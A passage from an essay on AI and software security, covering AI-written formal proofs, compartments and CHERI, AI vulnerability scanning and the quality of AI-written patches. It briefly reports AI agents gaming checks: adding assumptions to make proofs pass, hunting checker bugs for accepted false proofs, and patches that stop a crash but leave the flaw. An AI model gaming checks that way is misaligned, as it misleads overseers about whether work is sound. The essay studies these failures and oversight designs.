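The work took four weeks, according to the *WIRED* report quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026). The agents found no new flaws in the parts they examined. When the researchers gave the agents older versions with known flaws, they identified the flaws and showed that those versions could not pass. This is a useful check on the specifications, since a specification that required nothing would have accepted the faulty versions too.

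At seL4's rate of about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, 6.5 million lines would have taken 650 person-years. Even if all nine of the paper's authors had worked full-time for four weeks, they would have spent less than one person-year. This comparison overstates the speed-up, because AI-written proofs may be wordier, proofs about machine code need more detail, and the four weeks probably exclude building the system. But even if a human prover would have needed only one line in fifty, the speed-up would still be almost twentyfold.

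The program they verified was also much smaller than Signal as a whole. It was a test program built around the code for one-to-one messages, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). The proof leaves out group chats, the phone apps, key generation and side channels (leaks through timing and similar physical effects), according to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*. It doesn't cover Signal's servers either.

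Signal Shot is a broader public project to verify both the Signal protocol and its Rust code in Lean. Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the non-profit Lean FRO, which develops Lean, announced it in April 2026, according to de Moura's *Lean* (2026). Its first stage covers the abstract protocol and what an attacker could do to it. Cryspen, a verification company that had proved properties of one new component in 2025, described verification of the full codebase as "still some distance away" in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*. DeepMind's result has brought full verification closer, but most of the surrounding software remains unproved.

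Individuals can also do more with AI agents. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) describes spending five weeks directing agents to build a small compiler, a task scheduler, and a processor design. Machine-checked proofs cover the compiler and scheduler, but only part of the processor. Hickey is a specialist in formal methods, so his experience doesn't show what an ordinary developer could achieve.

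Agents still struggle to verify whole projects. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 small software projects with specifications, and 90 minutes to write the code and proofs for each. The best agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.5, proved 87% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 projects. No agent completed the ten hardest. The missing proofs mostly depended on facts about the whole program, which the agents had to discover and reuse in many places. In seven comparison runs, agents proved about 84% of the specifications that needed no intermediate results, but only 51% of those that needed a chain of four or more.

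We would expect this kind of difficulty from the square law. However, 90 minutes is a short time for a proof, and several agents were still writing when the time ran out. DeepMind's four weeks on one program show better what a determined effort can achieve.

Speeding up proofs also makes other work a larger share of the effort. If writing the specification takes a fifth of the total effort and AI speeds up only the rest, the whole project can become at most five times faster. Gwern uses Amdahl's law to reason in the same way.

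### Mathematics and messy software

AI's success in mathematics is only partly a guide to what it can do for software. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* contrasts the deep, general proofs of mathematics, which rest on few assumptions, with security proofs, which are wide, shallow and very specific, and may rest on many. A famous conjecture also already has a precise statement, which mathematicians have usually studied for years, whereas the essay notes that the intended behaviour of old software is often scattered across emails and bug reports. At Halden, nobody wrote down that the upload program should accept 70-character file names, although one customer relies on this.

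In *SWE-Proof* (2026), Ma, Mikek and colleagues measured how much formal specifications help a model solve programming problems. They took 500 real problems from Python projects and wrote a formal specification for each solution, with extensive checks. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 85% of the problems without a specification and about 95% with a correct one. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one.

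Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit. Most of those that failed described some functions accurately but left out others that the solution needed. At Halden, a model might specify who can open a document but leave out the search page, which shows the document's first few lines to anyone.

Ordinary tests are not a good substitute for formal verification. For about 27% of the problems, the model's solution passed every hidden test, but an auditor then found an input that made it give the wrong result.

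However, some valuable rules are short even for very long programs. A commenter on *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* gives the example that no program in a sandbox may write to a file outside it. Stating this rule doesn't require describing everything an operating system does, though proving it may still require many facts about the system. Donaldson's own project concerns the software that runs language models for users. Its specification is unusually clear because each model computes its next word by a definite mathematical function.

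In the same discussion, Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist who works on verified software, argued that recovering old specifications won't matter much in the long run. He suggested that AI could redesign a whole nuclear plant around the goal of producing electricity safely, instead of reconstructing the requirements of one old control program. This may be right eventually, but Halden would have to replace its own systems and persuade its customers to replace theirs. Until then, someone has to find out what the old programs do and which parts of that behaviour people need.

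### Flaws in and around verified systems

Unlike a list of known attacks, a proof can block attacks that nobody has thought of. But this works only if the specification rules out the harmful behaviour, as *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* notes. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites a 2024 paper that found ten specification bugs in real libraries, including an AWS encryption library.

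A rule can also be missing because nobody thought to examine that part of the system. *Federated Formal Verification* describes an error in financial settlement software that multiplied a charge by a trillion. The verification campaign found the error by modelling the financial arithmetic, which the earlier projects cited in the paper had not done.

Cryptographic code is a disputed case. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (February 2026) reported flaws in cryptographic libraries that CE Labs had partly verified. CE Labs replied that no one had yet found a bug in the verified code itself. A follow-up, Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026), found that the proofs for one version of a digital-signature program, which uses special processor instructions, relied on a wrong specification. Symbolic Software says this error makes the proofs unsound,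 so they no longer guarantee what they were meant to.

The two companies disagree partly about which parts of the library are verified. The answer matters for judging formal verification, because a flaw in unproved code is not evidence against a proof, but it matters much less to a customer, who installs the whole library and can be attacked through any part of it.

Verification tools can also be wrong. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* describes using an AI model to search five of them, which turned up confirmed soundness bugs in four (z3, Rocq, Kani and Verus). Such bugs could let a tool accept a false claim. Donaldson has also found bugs in verification tools, but isn't fully convinced that they are dangerous in practice. An honest developer would have to hit one by accident. An AI system that searches hard for any proof the checker will accept seems more likely to find one,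 so it makes sense to check important proofs with a second, independently written checker.

Other attacks exploit things the proof doesn't cover. Timing leaks in hardware affect verified code just as they affect memory-safe code, and an unverified program running alongside a verified one can expose the same data. If an intruder persuades the Halden dispatcher to give up her password, an access check that works perfectly will still give the intruder everything her account is allowed to see.

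### Why a bounded service can write proofs

Proof-writing suits a bounded service because nobody has to trust whoever writes the proof. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step and rejects an invalid proof whether a professor or an AI system wrote it. Donaldson describes the AI as a fallible generator of candidates, whose mistakes waste time and computing power but can't make a working checker accept a false proof. This check is much stronger than the tests available to AI translators.

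The checker can't verify that the rule is the right one, so the AI must not be able to change the rule. In DeepMind's system, a person guides the agent that writes specifications, and separate agents then have to prove the approved version. Without this separation, an agent could prove Halden's access check by adding an assumption that every visitor has logged in. In *Vero*, the grader rejected the best agent's attempt as cheating for about 14% of the specifications that agent failed to prove. Ye and colleagues guard against this by copying only the permitted parts of an agent's work into a fresh project and rejecting any assumptions it has added.

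The agents can have a lot of freedom within these limits. They may work for weeks and choose their own steps but, like AI translators, they never need to access live systems or act within seconds. Hickey gives each attempt a fixed budget, after which the agent must stop and report failure. He reads the statements that the agents prove but never the proofs.

The same kind of service could keep proofs up to date. Adding one feature to seL4 took about a person-year of new proof work, which is a serious obstacle for software that changes every week. Donaldson cites growing evidence that language models are good at repairing proofs. The service would start repairing the proof after each change to the code and stop when the checker accepts the new one.

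### Measuring how proof scales

To test the square law, researchers need to know how much effort it takes to verify several larger programs, including the time people spend on specifications. The essay suggests widely used candidates such as the compression library zlib, with 55,000 lines, and the data-transfer library libcurl, with 149,000. Libcurl is 2.7 times as long, so verifying it should take about 7.3 times the effort under the square law, but only 2.7 times if effort grows in proportion to code length.

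One pair of programs wouldn't be enough, because libcurl might simply be harder to verify. Researchers could get better data by verifying each program in stages and recording the hours and computing costs as the verified part grows from 10,000 lines to 20,000 and then 40,000. They should do this both with separate modules and with one large proof, using the same AI system and proving the same kinds of properties.

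Developers would then have to maintain the verified programs for at least two years while independent attackers searched them for flaws. Researchers would record whether each flaw came from the checker, the specification or code outside the proof. Suppose one of 20 flaws came from the checker, 12 from cases missing in the specification, and seven from code outside the proof. Making proofs easier to produce would then do little to prevent the 12 specification flaws, and the developers should spend more time working out what the program must never do.

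## Whether compartments can contain a breach without a responder

Safe languages and proofs help keep an intruder from taking over a program. Compartments limit what the intruder gets if that fails. Halden therefore has to work out what someone who controls the upload server can reach with the server's passwords, permissions and network connections.

### Barriers inside a network

Companies can build compartments at several levels:

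- A process sandbox limits the files and connections one program may use, so a hijacked upload program can't open payroll files on the same machine.
- A virtual machine gives a group of programs what looks like a computer of their own, so an intruder with full control of one can't read the memory of its neighbours.
- Network segmentation blocks connections between parts of a network, so the upload server can't contact dispatch even with the right password.
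- Short-lived credentials expire after minutes or hours, so a password copied on Monday is useless on Tuesday.
- Zero-trust access checks examine every request, wherever it comes from, so an intruder gains nothing merely by being inside the network.

Zero trust usually means a design with several parts. Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky (2026), in *Operationalizing a Cybersecurity Strategy for the United States*, list these as authentication, authorization, segmentation, encryption and continuous monitoring. They blame missing segmentation for breaches at 22 Danish energy operators, and say the British Library lost significant amounts of data because it couldn't immediately stop intruders moving between systems. These cases show that open internal networks are dangerous, but not how often segmentation would have protected the victim.

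Many organisations still lack these barriers because old equipment often can't support them. The US Defense Department, which has far more money and expertise than Halden, aims to finish adding them to its ordinary computer systems in 2027. Its initial target for industrial equipment is 2030 for some systems and several years later for others.

### What one foothold reaches

Suppose Halden runs ten services, including upload, document storage, billing, customer records, dispatch and payroll. An intruder controls the upload server and can use any password stored there. As a worst case, assume they take over every service that accepts one of those passwords, then do the same with the passwords stored on each service they take over.

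If all ten services share one credential, the intruder reaches all ten. If each has its own and stores no others, the intruder reaches only the upload server. Real services have to work together, however, so Halden might allow these links:

```
upload → document storage → billing → customer records
```

Each arrow means the first service holds a password for the second. The other six services have no links. The table gives the number of services an intruder reaches, including the one where they start.

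| Credentials | Starting at the upload server | Average over all ten starting points |
|---|---|---|
| One shared by all services | 10 | 10 |
| Ten separate, no links | 1 | 1 |
| Ten separate, with the links above | 4 | 1.6 |
| The same, but billing also stores an administrator's password for everything | 10 | 3.7 |

In the last row, Halden has done nearly all the work of separating its services, and an intruder who starts at the upload server still gets everything. Where a company keeps its most powerful passwords can therefore matter more than how many it has. (Credentials also helped the agents that broke into Hugging Face to spread.)

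The worst case is often too pessimistic, because an intruder can have permission to use a service without controlling it. If the upload server is only allowed to add files to storage, the intruder needs another flaw to take over storage. If an intruder who starts at the upload server gains control across each link one time in five, they control about 1.25 services on average (1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008).

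### Pointers that software cannot forge

Virtual machines suit whole services but are clumsy for a single library inside a program. An operating system can run the library as a separate process, but the processor has to switch between the library and the program, and the program often has to copy data across. Developers therefore tend to leave libraries together in one large compartment.

CHERI, a set of processor extensions that the University of Cambridge and SRI International began developing around 2010, makes smaller compartments practical. An ordinary pointer is just the number of a memory location, and a program can calculate any number. CHERI replaces it with a capability, which combines the address with limits on its use. For the 64 bytes that the upload program sets aside for a file name, the capability might contain:

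```
address      1000
bounds       1000 to 1063
permissions  read, write
tag          valid
```

The first three items fit into 128 bits on CHERI versions of RISC-V, an open family of processor designs. The tag is one extra bit that the hardware keeps separately, where ordinary writes can't set it. *CHERI with a Linux on top* (Edge, 2025) reports a talk in which Carl Shaw of the processor company Codasip explained that a program can make a capability only from another valid capability, and that the new one can't grant more than the old one did.

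When the computer starts, one capability covers all of its memory. The operating system derives narrower capabilities for each program, and each program derives still narrower ones for its objects. The compiler automates most of this, so programmers can leave most C code unchanged.

If an attacker sends a 200-character file name, the program copies the first 64 characters. The next one would go to address 1064, which is outside the bounds, so the processor blocks the write and the program normally stops. The address of the instructions to run next is also stored as a capability. If another flaw let the attacker overwrite it with ordinary data, the hardware would clear its tag and the processor would not jump there.

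Bounds checks don't catch use-after-free errors. To prevent them, CHERI systems can quarantine freed memory, search for capabilities that still point to it, and revoke them before reusing the memory. The search takes time, and it doesn't protect the stack, where a program keeps short-lived data.

The same rules create compartments. The upload program can give its image library one capability for reading the picture and another for writing the result. An attacker who takes over the library has no capability for other customers' documents and can't make one. The program and library can share the picture without copying it or running as separate processes, which makes it practical to use many compartments. Rust alone doesn't provide this protection, since a flaw in unsafe code can expose all of a program's memory.

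### Why memory tagging is weaker

Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement, a different kind of hardware protection, relies partly on memory tagging. Apple says it runs on A19 and M5 processors or later. The hardware labels each piece of memory with one of 16 tags, and each pointer carries the tag of the memory it should use. If the tags differ, the program stops.

8kSec's *Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) on iOS Deep Dive* explains that neighbouring buffers get different tags, so a file name that runs into the next buffer always causes a mismatch. That guarantee depends on the policy for assigning tags. A pointer to elsewhere in memory could match by chance, one time in 16 if the tags are random. An attacker who could retry after each crash would have a better than even chance of success within 11 attempts, although that many crashes should alert someone.

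Attackers may also learn the tags. In 2024, researchers from Seoul National University and Samsung Research published TikTag, an attack that leaks tags through side effects of the processor's predictions. Apple has added measures to keep its tags secret, whereas CHERI doesn't rely on secret tags. *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit* (mjtsai, 2026) quotes researchers who, with help from Claude Mythos Preview, went from an ordinary account to full control of an M5 Mac despite Apple's protection.

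### What CHERI would have stopped

In *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA* (2020), Microsoft security researchers Joly, ElSherei and Amar assessed CHERI against every memory-safety flaw reported to the company in 2019. They concluded that CHERI and other protections together would have reliably stopped at least two-thirds of them. If memory errors were about 70% of Microsoft's flaws that year, this is roughly 47% of the total. They also wrote working exploits for a CHERI test system and found that it needed better protection against use-after-free and type confusion.

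Much of the benefit depends on protecting released memory. Microsoft's *An Armful of CHERIs* (2022) estimates that bounds and existing protections would have prevented about 43% of the 2019 flaws. Adding protection for released memory on the heap, where a program keeps its longer-lived data, would have raised that to almost 70%.

*Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 439 flaws in the Linux and FreeBSD kernels and found a similar gap. CHERI would block 61% of the flaws with protection for released memory, but only 35% without it. The lower figure better describes current CHERI kernels, because CheriBSD, the CHERI version of FreeBSD, doesn't yet have this protection for its kernel. A kernel may allocate memory for every network packet, and Li and colleagues aren't sure that anyone can make the search this protection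 relies on fast enough.

In a comparison using an earlier collection of device driver flaws, Rust would block 84% and CHERI 70% or 38%, depending on the same protection. But CHERI requires much less work. Converting the main FreeBSD kernel to CHERI took seven months.

Desktop software may be easier still to convert. In *Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem*, Watson, Laurie and Richardson (2021) compiled about 6 million lines of C and C++ for CHERI in roughly three months of one person's work, changing 0.026% of the lines, or about 1,600. Rewriting the same code by hand would cost $6 billion at Wallach's rate. They judged that CHERI would probably have mitigated 91% of past flaws in the display system X11, 82% in the interface library Qt and 43% in the KDE desktop.

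All three authors had helped develop CHERI, and two worked at Cambridge. They ran the software on an emulator with limited testing, and only sketched the compartments on a whiteboard. The number of changed lines is therefore good evidence that the code compiles easily, but weaker evidence that it would all work reliably. It is also little help in estimating the work of dividing the software into compartments, since somebody has to decide where the boundaries go and what may cross them.

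### Speed, cost and chips on sale

CHERI slows processors down slightly. Shaw said that it adds less than 5% to the chip area of Codasip's X730 design and reduces performance by less than 5%. *CVA6 CHERI Performance* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that another processor completed 1.02 instructions per cycle with CHERI and 1.09 without, or about 6% fewer. Programs with many pointers may slow down more, because CHERI's pointers, called capabilities, are twice the size of ordinary 64-bit pointers, so a 64-byte block of fast memory holds four instead of eight.

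Availability is a bigger problem than speed. CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Products* lists only one chip, SCI Semiconductor's ICENI. The other hardware it lists consists of development boards and processor designs that manufacturers can license, such as the X730. ICENI is a microcontroller, a small processor for embedded devices, and runs at up to 250 MHz, according to CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026). Tech.eu's *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory safe chips* (2026) reports that by September 2026 SCI Semiconductor had orders worth over £2 million and had raised £5 million to increase production.

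Halden might soon be able to buy truck trackers with such a chip, but not an ordinary server. Finney (2026) surveyed organisations interested in CHERI for *CHERI Adoption Study* and put the lack of chips, including ones that can run Linux, and basic support first among the interim obstacles. The software isn't ready either. Shaw said in 2025 that work on dividing Linux into compartments was only beginning, and agreed that it would be "very challenging" for the kernel. For now, most companies have to rely on sandboxes, virtual machines and segmented networks.

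### Ways around the barriers

Many of these barriers depend on something that several compartments share. If all ten Halden services trust the same login server, an intruder who controls that server can issue a valid credential for each of them, even if the services use separate passwords. An administrator account that can manage every service creates the same problem. Halden can give administrators a separate account for each group of services, and grant the widest rights for an hour at a time.

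Sandboxes usually share a kernel, and virtual machines on the same computer share a hypervisor. A flaw in either may open every compartment above it. The correctness proof of seL4 greatly reduces this risk for one small kernel, but Linux is thousands of times larger. Halden can put its most important services on separate computers, although this costs more and won't help if the same administrator's password works on all of them.

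Permissions also tend to widen. An engineer might give the customer records service access to payroll for an audit in March and forget to remove it. An intruder who could reach four services in February could now reach five. Listing unused permissions every month and proposing to remove them is a good job for a bounded service. A person should check the list, because Halden may need some permissions only once a year.

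The hardest attacks to block use permissions exactly as the designers intended. Billing has to look up customers, so an intruder who controls billing can ask for all 40,000 records, one at a time. Every request comes from the right service with the right credential. If dispatch accepts delivery orders from the upload server, the intruder can also send a false order and redirect a truck. Neither CHERI nor segmentation can detect that the order is false.

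Halden can still restrict the interface. If billing normally needs 60 records an hour, copying all 40,000 would take 400 hours, or nearly 17 days, at a limit of 100 an hour. For deliveries, Halden could require the customer to confirm any change of address through a separate channel.

### How containment changes the demand for autonomy

The limit on billing doesn't stop the theft by itself, but it gives an engineer days to notice. Compartments reduce the need for autonomy mainly by giving people more time to respond. On an open network, Halden may need software to act before its engineer logs in. If an attacker needs a day to reach the next compartment, the engineer can investigate in the morning.

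Boundaries between compartments delay an intruder, but the benefit depends on someone using that time to respond. Suppose an intruder has a 5% chance each day of getting through a boundary. If nobody responds, the chance of getting through is 79% within 30 days (1 − 0.95^30) and 99% within 90 days. If Halden removes the intruder after two days, the chance is about 10%. An AI attacker might make many more attempts a day, which would give Halden less time.

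This calculation assumes that the boundary has a weakness to find. Some boundaries may have none, but a company can rarely be sure of that, because a network has many boundaries and staff change them. Some harm is also possible even if every boundary holds, because an intruder on the upload server can copy the customers' documents stored there.

Compartments also reduce the cost of responding automatically. Suppose a detection rule raises 20 false alarms a year. If each one shuts down the whole network at a cost of $50,000, Halden loses $1 million a year. Shutting down only the upload server, at $500 each time, would reduce that to $10,000. Halden could reasonably let software shut down the upload server without asking anyone. The software would act fast, but it would need authority to stop only that one service, and it could follow a fixed rule.

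A fixed rule may still miss an intruder who stays quiet and uses permitted requests, so Halden also needs the continuous monitoring that Kramer and colleagues include in zero trust. The monitor can wait for a person's approval before acting if the barriers leave enough time. If they don't, as with a login server that gives access to everything, Halden needs a faster response or a better barrier.

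### Timing an intruder nobody stops

Researchers could measure how long compartments delay attackers by building two copies of a company network that differ only in their internal barriers. They would give attackers control of the same server in each, have nobody respond, and record how long the attackers took to reach dispatch or copy the customer records. They would need many different attackers, both human teams and AI agents, and each attempt would have to run for weeks, since a one-day exercise can't measure persistence.

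The fastest attacks matter more than the median. Suppose dividing the network raises the median time to reach dispatch from 40 minutes to three days, and the fastest tenth of attacks on the divided network take up to two hours. An engineer who can respond within an hour of the break-in would then be in time for at least nine attacks in ten. But if the fastest tenth still take only five minutes because they go through the login server, Halden should fix that server before relying on the engineer.

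Researchers would also have to measure how long real companies take to notice an intruder, because the engineer's hour starts only when an alarm reaches her. They should repeat the test on the same network a year later, after staff have added new services and temporary permissions. If the median had fallen from three days to three hours, Halden would need to review its permissions much more often than once a year.

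## Whether defenders can find and fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them

For years, much of the world's software will still be written in unsafe languages, lack formal proofs and sit behind imperfect barriers. Its defenders have to find each flaw and install a fix on the affected machines before an attacker exploits it. AI has made flaws much easier for both sides to find, so the outcome now depends more on what each side does after finding one.

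### From a scan to an installed fix

Suppose Halden's upload program still has a flaw that nobody knows about. Removing it takes six tasks, and AI can help with all of them:

1. Scan: search the vendor's code and list possible flaws.
2. Confirm: produce an input that triggers each flaw, and discard false alarms and duplicates.
3. Write a fix: change the code to remove the flaw.
4. Test: check that the attack no longer works and that ordinary uploads still do.
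5. Release: approve the new version and publish it.
6. Install: put the new version on Halden's server.

A bounded service can do the first four steps on a copy of the code, and each step produces a result that a person or another program can check. Releasing a fix requires the vendor's authority, and installing it changes a machine that Halden's customers are using. Only the installer needs permission to change a live system, even though a scan may run for days.

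### What AI systems have found and fixed

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested the first four tasks with no human help. In the final, in August 2025, systems from seven teams worked for about 143 hours on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that together they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. (The 77% that the second International AI Safety Report credits to one system seems to be this combined result, calculated before DARPA corrected the number of planted flaws from 70 to 63.) The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and patched 11 of them. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

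DARPA's figure of about $152 per task covers more than repaired flaws. According to the *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a successful "task" could be a patch, a proof that a flaw exists, a judgement on someone else's report, or a bundle of related findings. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted and real flaws they patched. A single team would probably have spent less per flaw, since all seven were searching the same code.

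In a later study of the competition, *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) counted 25 real flaws, of which the systems had patched 12. They attribute most of the gap in the teams' scores to reliability. One program needed about a terabyte of disk space to build, which may be why two leading systems stopped scoring partway through.

Microsoft's MDASH concentrates on scanning for flaws and confirming them. According to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed*, the system maps the code and sends specialised agents to look for suspicious passages. Other agents then argue for and against each finding. MDASH merges duplicates and, where it can, builds an input that triggers the flaw. It found all 21 flaws that Microsoft had planted in an unpublished device driver, with no false alarms, and helped researchers find 16 new flaws in Windows, four of them critical.

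One flaw that Microsoft describes shows why these searches used to need an expert. A Windows service copied a record containing a memory address, but didn't copy the memory at that address. The service then released the same memory twice, once for each record, which an attacker could exploit by sending two network packets. The relevant code spanned six files, and the best evidence of a mistake was that another part of the program handled a similar copy correctly.

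Microsoft also ran MDASH on old versions of two Windows components, and the tool found 96% in one and 100% in the other of the flaws the company had confirmed over five years. Microsoft, which is testing the product with customers, cautions that these results don't predict how many future flaws MDASH will find.

### The backlog at Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also scans open-source programs itself and reports what it finds to their maintainers. By 2 November, its models had produced 37,966 "candidates". *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) defines these as every distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it, so many may not be real.

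Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to a count by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, cited in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since early September.

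The true number of fixes is higher than 217. Anthropic (2026) knows of patches for 629 of the 5,087 flaws it has disclosed. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) noted that in September Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patches, while its ledger listed 202. *Glasswing* (KIberblick, 2026) points out that neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

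Even by Anthropic's own figures, maintainers have patched only about one in eight of the flaws it has disclosed. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows 1,596 disclosed flaws and 97 known patches in May. Since then, Anthropic has disclosed about 150 flaws a week, while maintainers have patched about 23. The patched share has doubled to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws has tripled to about 4,500.

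The main constraint on defenders is the time people have to review possible flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found over 29,000 possible vulnerabilities by October but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. The company now lets maintainers request scans and check the results themselves, which shifts some of the work to them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, examined 34 of the 45 reports he received. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, and he had yet to decide on the other nine. Curl is only one project, and researchers have already searched it heavily, so other maintainers may find more of their reports useful.

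Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and he doubts that the rest are much use to them. He may be right, but we would also expect a low number if defenders had found the flaws first and fixed them in time.

### Patches that stop a crash and leave its cause

If people are the bottleneck, AI could also write the fixes. Testers usually rerun the input that first triggered the flaw and pass the patch if the program no longer crashes.

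Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, show how this can go wrong with a flaw in mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language. Mruby first compiles a program and then runs the result. The two stages are supposed to follow the same rule:

```
compiler:  if a call has 15 or more arguments, pack them into a list
runner:    if a call has 15 or more arguments, read them from the list
```

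For one kind of statement, a counting error in the compiler meant that 15 arguments were not packed into a list. The runner then treated the first argument as the address of a list and crashed when it read memory it should not have accessed. The developers corrected the count in the compiler. An AI agent instead made the runner check that the first argument was a list, which stopped the crash. But other parts of the runner also assumed the arguments were packed, without checking. If the first argument was itself a list, the program treated it as the whole set of arguments and gave a wrong answer without warning.

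Shen and colleagues tested 11 agents on 213 flaws whose causes lay outside the functions named in the crash report. They ran each patch against many variations of the original attack and checked whether harmless inputs still gave the right results. The best agent stopped the original crash in 97.2% of the tasks, but only 59.2% of its patches passed every check. Raising its budget from $5 to $25 per task raised that share to only 61.5%. A manual review found that 7.1% of this agent's accepted patches left part of the cause in place, which the tests had missed.

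These flaws were chosen to be hard for agents that look only at the crash, so the result is probably worse than for an average flaw. A broader set of bugs showed a similar gap. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) collected 112 bugs from 84 projects, along with the tests the maintainers had written for their own fixes. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the newest Claude model in that study stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' tests only about 61% of the time. Some patches that failed may still have been secure. For example, one possible patch for PHP, a language used on many websites, closes the hole by rejecting unusual inputs, including some that PHP is supposed to accept.

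The lowest success rate comes from *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a study by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet for the password-manager company 1Password. It used six serious flaws that had become public between March and May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. Each real fix had required changes in several places. ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each wrote 540 patches per flaw. The researchers varied how freely the models could work and what information they had, and some prompts were wrong about the cause or the right fix. Both models graded every patch, and people reviewed the cases where the models disagreed.

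After excluding 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked for the official fix, 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports these results for the remaining 6,080:

- 26.0% removed the flaw and changed nothing else of importance.
- 20.1% removed the flaw but also changed how the program behaved.
- 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both.

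The model produced clean fixes 31% of the time when it had only correct information and 15% of the time when the information was wrong. The study covered six difficult flaws, so it can't show how well AI patches ordinary ones, and 1Password has since acknowledged feedback that its constraints may have held the models back. But the study suggests that a mistaken bug report can make a bad patch much more likely.

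An attempt cost $2 to $3. At a success rate of 26%, a developer would need about four attempts to get one clean fix, or roughly $10. If an engineer then spends an hour checking each of the four patches at $100 an hour, finding the good one costs about $400, or 40 times as much as writing them. Better tests would therefore save more than cheaper models. Zhang and colleagues found that, of the patches that passed every automatic check, 38% from one simple AI agent and 46% from another were still wrong. For two of the more accurate competition systems, 16% and 21% of submitted patches were wrong. The more accurate systems tended to try several attacks on each patch, search the patched program for new crashes, or have a model review the change.

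### Attackers who start from the patch

Attackers have an easier job than defenders. They need only one working exploit and can discard failed attempts without harming a customer. They can also use a published patch to locate the flaw it fixes.

In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a system that automatically turns software patches into exploits. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) explains that the system continuously compares widely used programs before and after their vendors patch them, infers which flaw each patch removed, then writes an exploit and launches it. No person is involved at any stage. Data on the attackers' server suggested that they were targeting French media, entertainment and education websites.

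Automated attack tools still waste a lot of effort. After PHP's developers patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most didn't work. Automated attacks also leave conspicuous traces, so monitoring software is more likely to catch them.

Zero-day attacks, which installing patches faster can't prevent, are increasing too. Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August, compared with averages of 11 a month earlier in 2026 and eight a month in 2025. One month could be unusual, and investigators may have become better at noticing these attacks, but a near-tripling from 2025 is unlikely to be chance alone.

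Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and that share has hardly changed, according to VulnCheck figures in Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). But the number of recorded flaws has more than doubled, to over 100,000 by mid-November. If the share is the same, the number exploited has risen from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. Halden's engineers then have to find twice as many dangerous flaws among twice as many recorded ones.

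### Why installation is the slow step

Once a patch exists, the danger to Halden depends on how long the company takes to install it. Suppose it takes 43 days, the median that Verizon found. If attackers need 20 days to build an exploit from the patch, Halden is exposed for 23 days. If AI reduces their time to one day, Halden is exposed for 42 days. Even faster attackers could add at most one more day, and almost all of the exposure comes from Halden's delay in installing the patch. An AI that writes patches in 45 minutes does not shorten that delay.

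*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) calls companies with old software, few security staff and slow patching "trailing-edge organizations". Many companies seem to fit this description. The paper cites a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

The credit-reporting company Equifax responded quickly to a software flaw in 2017 but was still breached through it. On 6 March, the developers of Apache Struts, a tool for building websites, announced a serious flaw. Equifax warned its staff and patched its systems within days but missed one old web application. Attackers broke in through that application on 13 May, went unnoticed for 76 days, and took records on about 148 million Americans.

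Equifax had the patch and knew it was urgent, but it had no reliable list of which machines ran Struts and depended on employees to remember. An audit years earlier had recommended a proper inventory and automatic patching, but the company had done neither in time. Keeping such an inventory is a good task for a bounded service, which could check it every hour against newly announced flaws. The service would need permission to inspect every machine on the network, but not to change any of them.

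Murphy and Stone argue that slow patching was tolerable for many companies while skilled attackers were scarce, but that cheap AI attacks make it much riskier. A small company like Halden might once have left a flaw open for two months without anyone trying to exploit it, but an automated system that attacks every vulnerable server it finds would attack Halden's too.

### What haste costs

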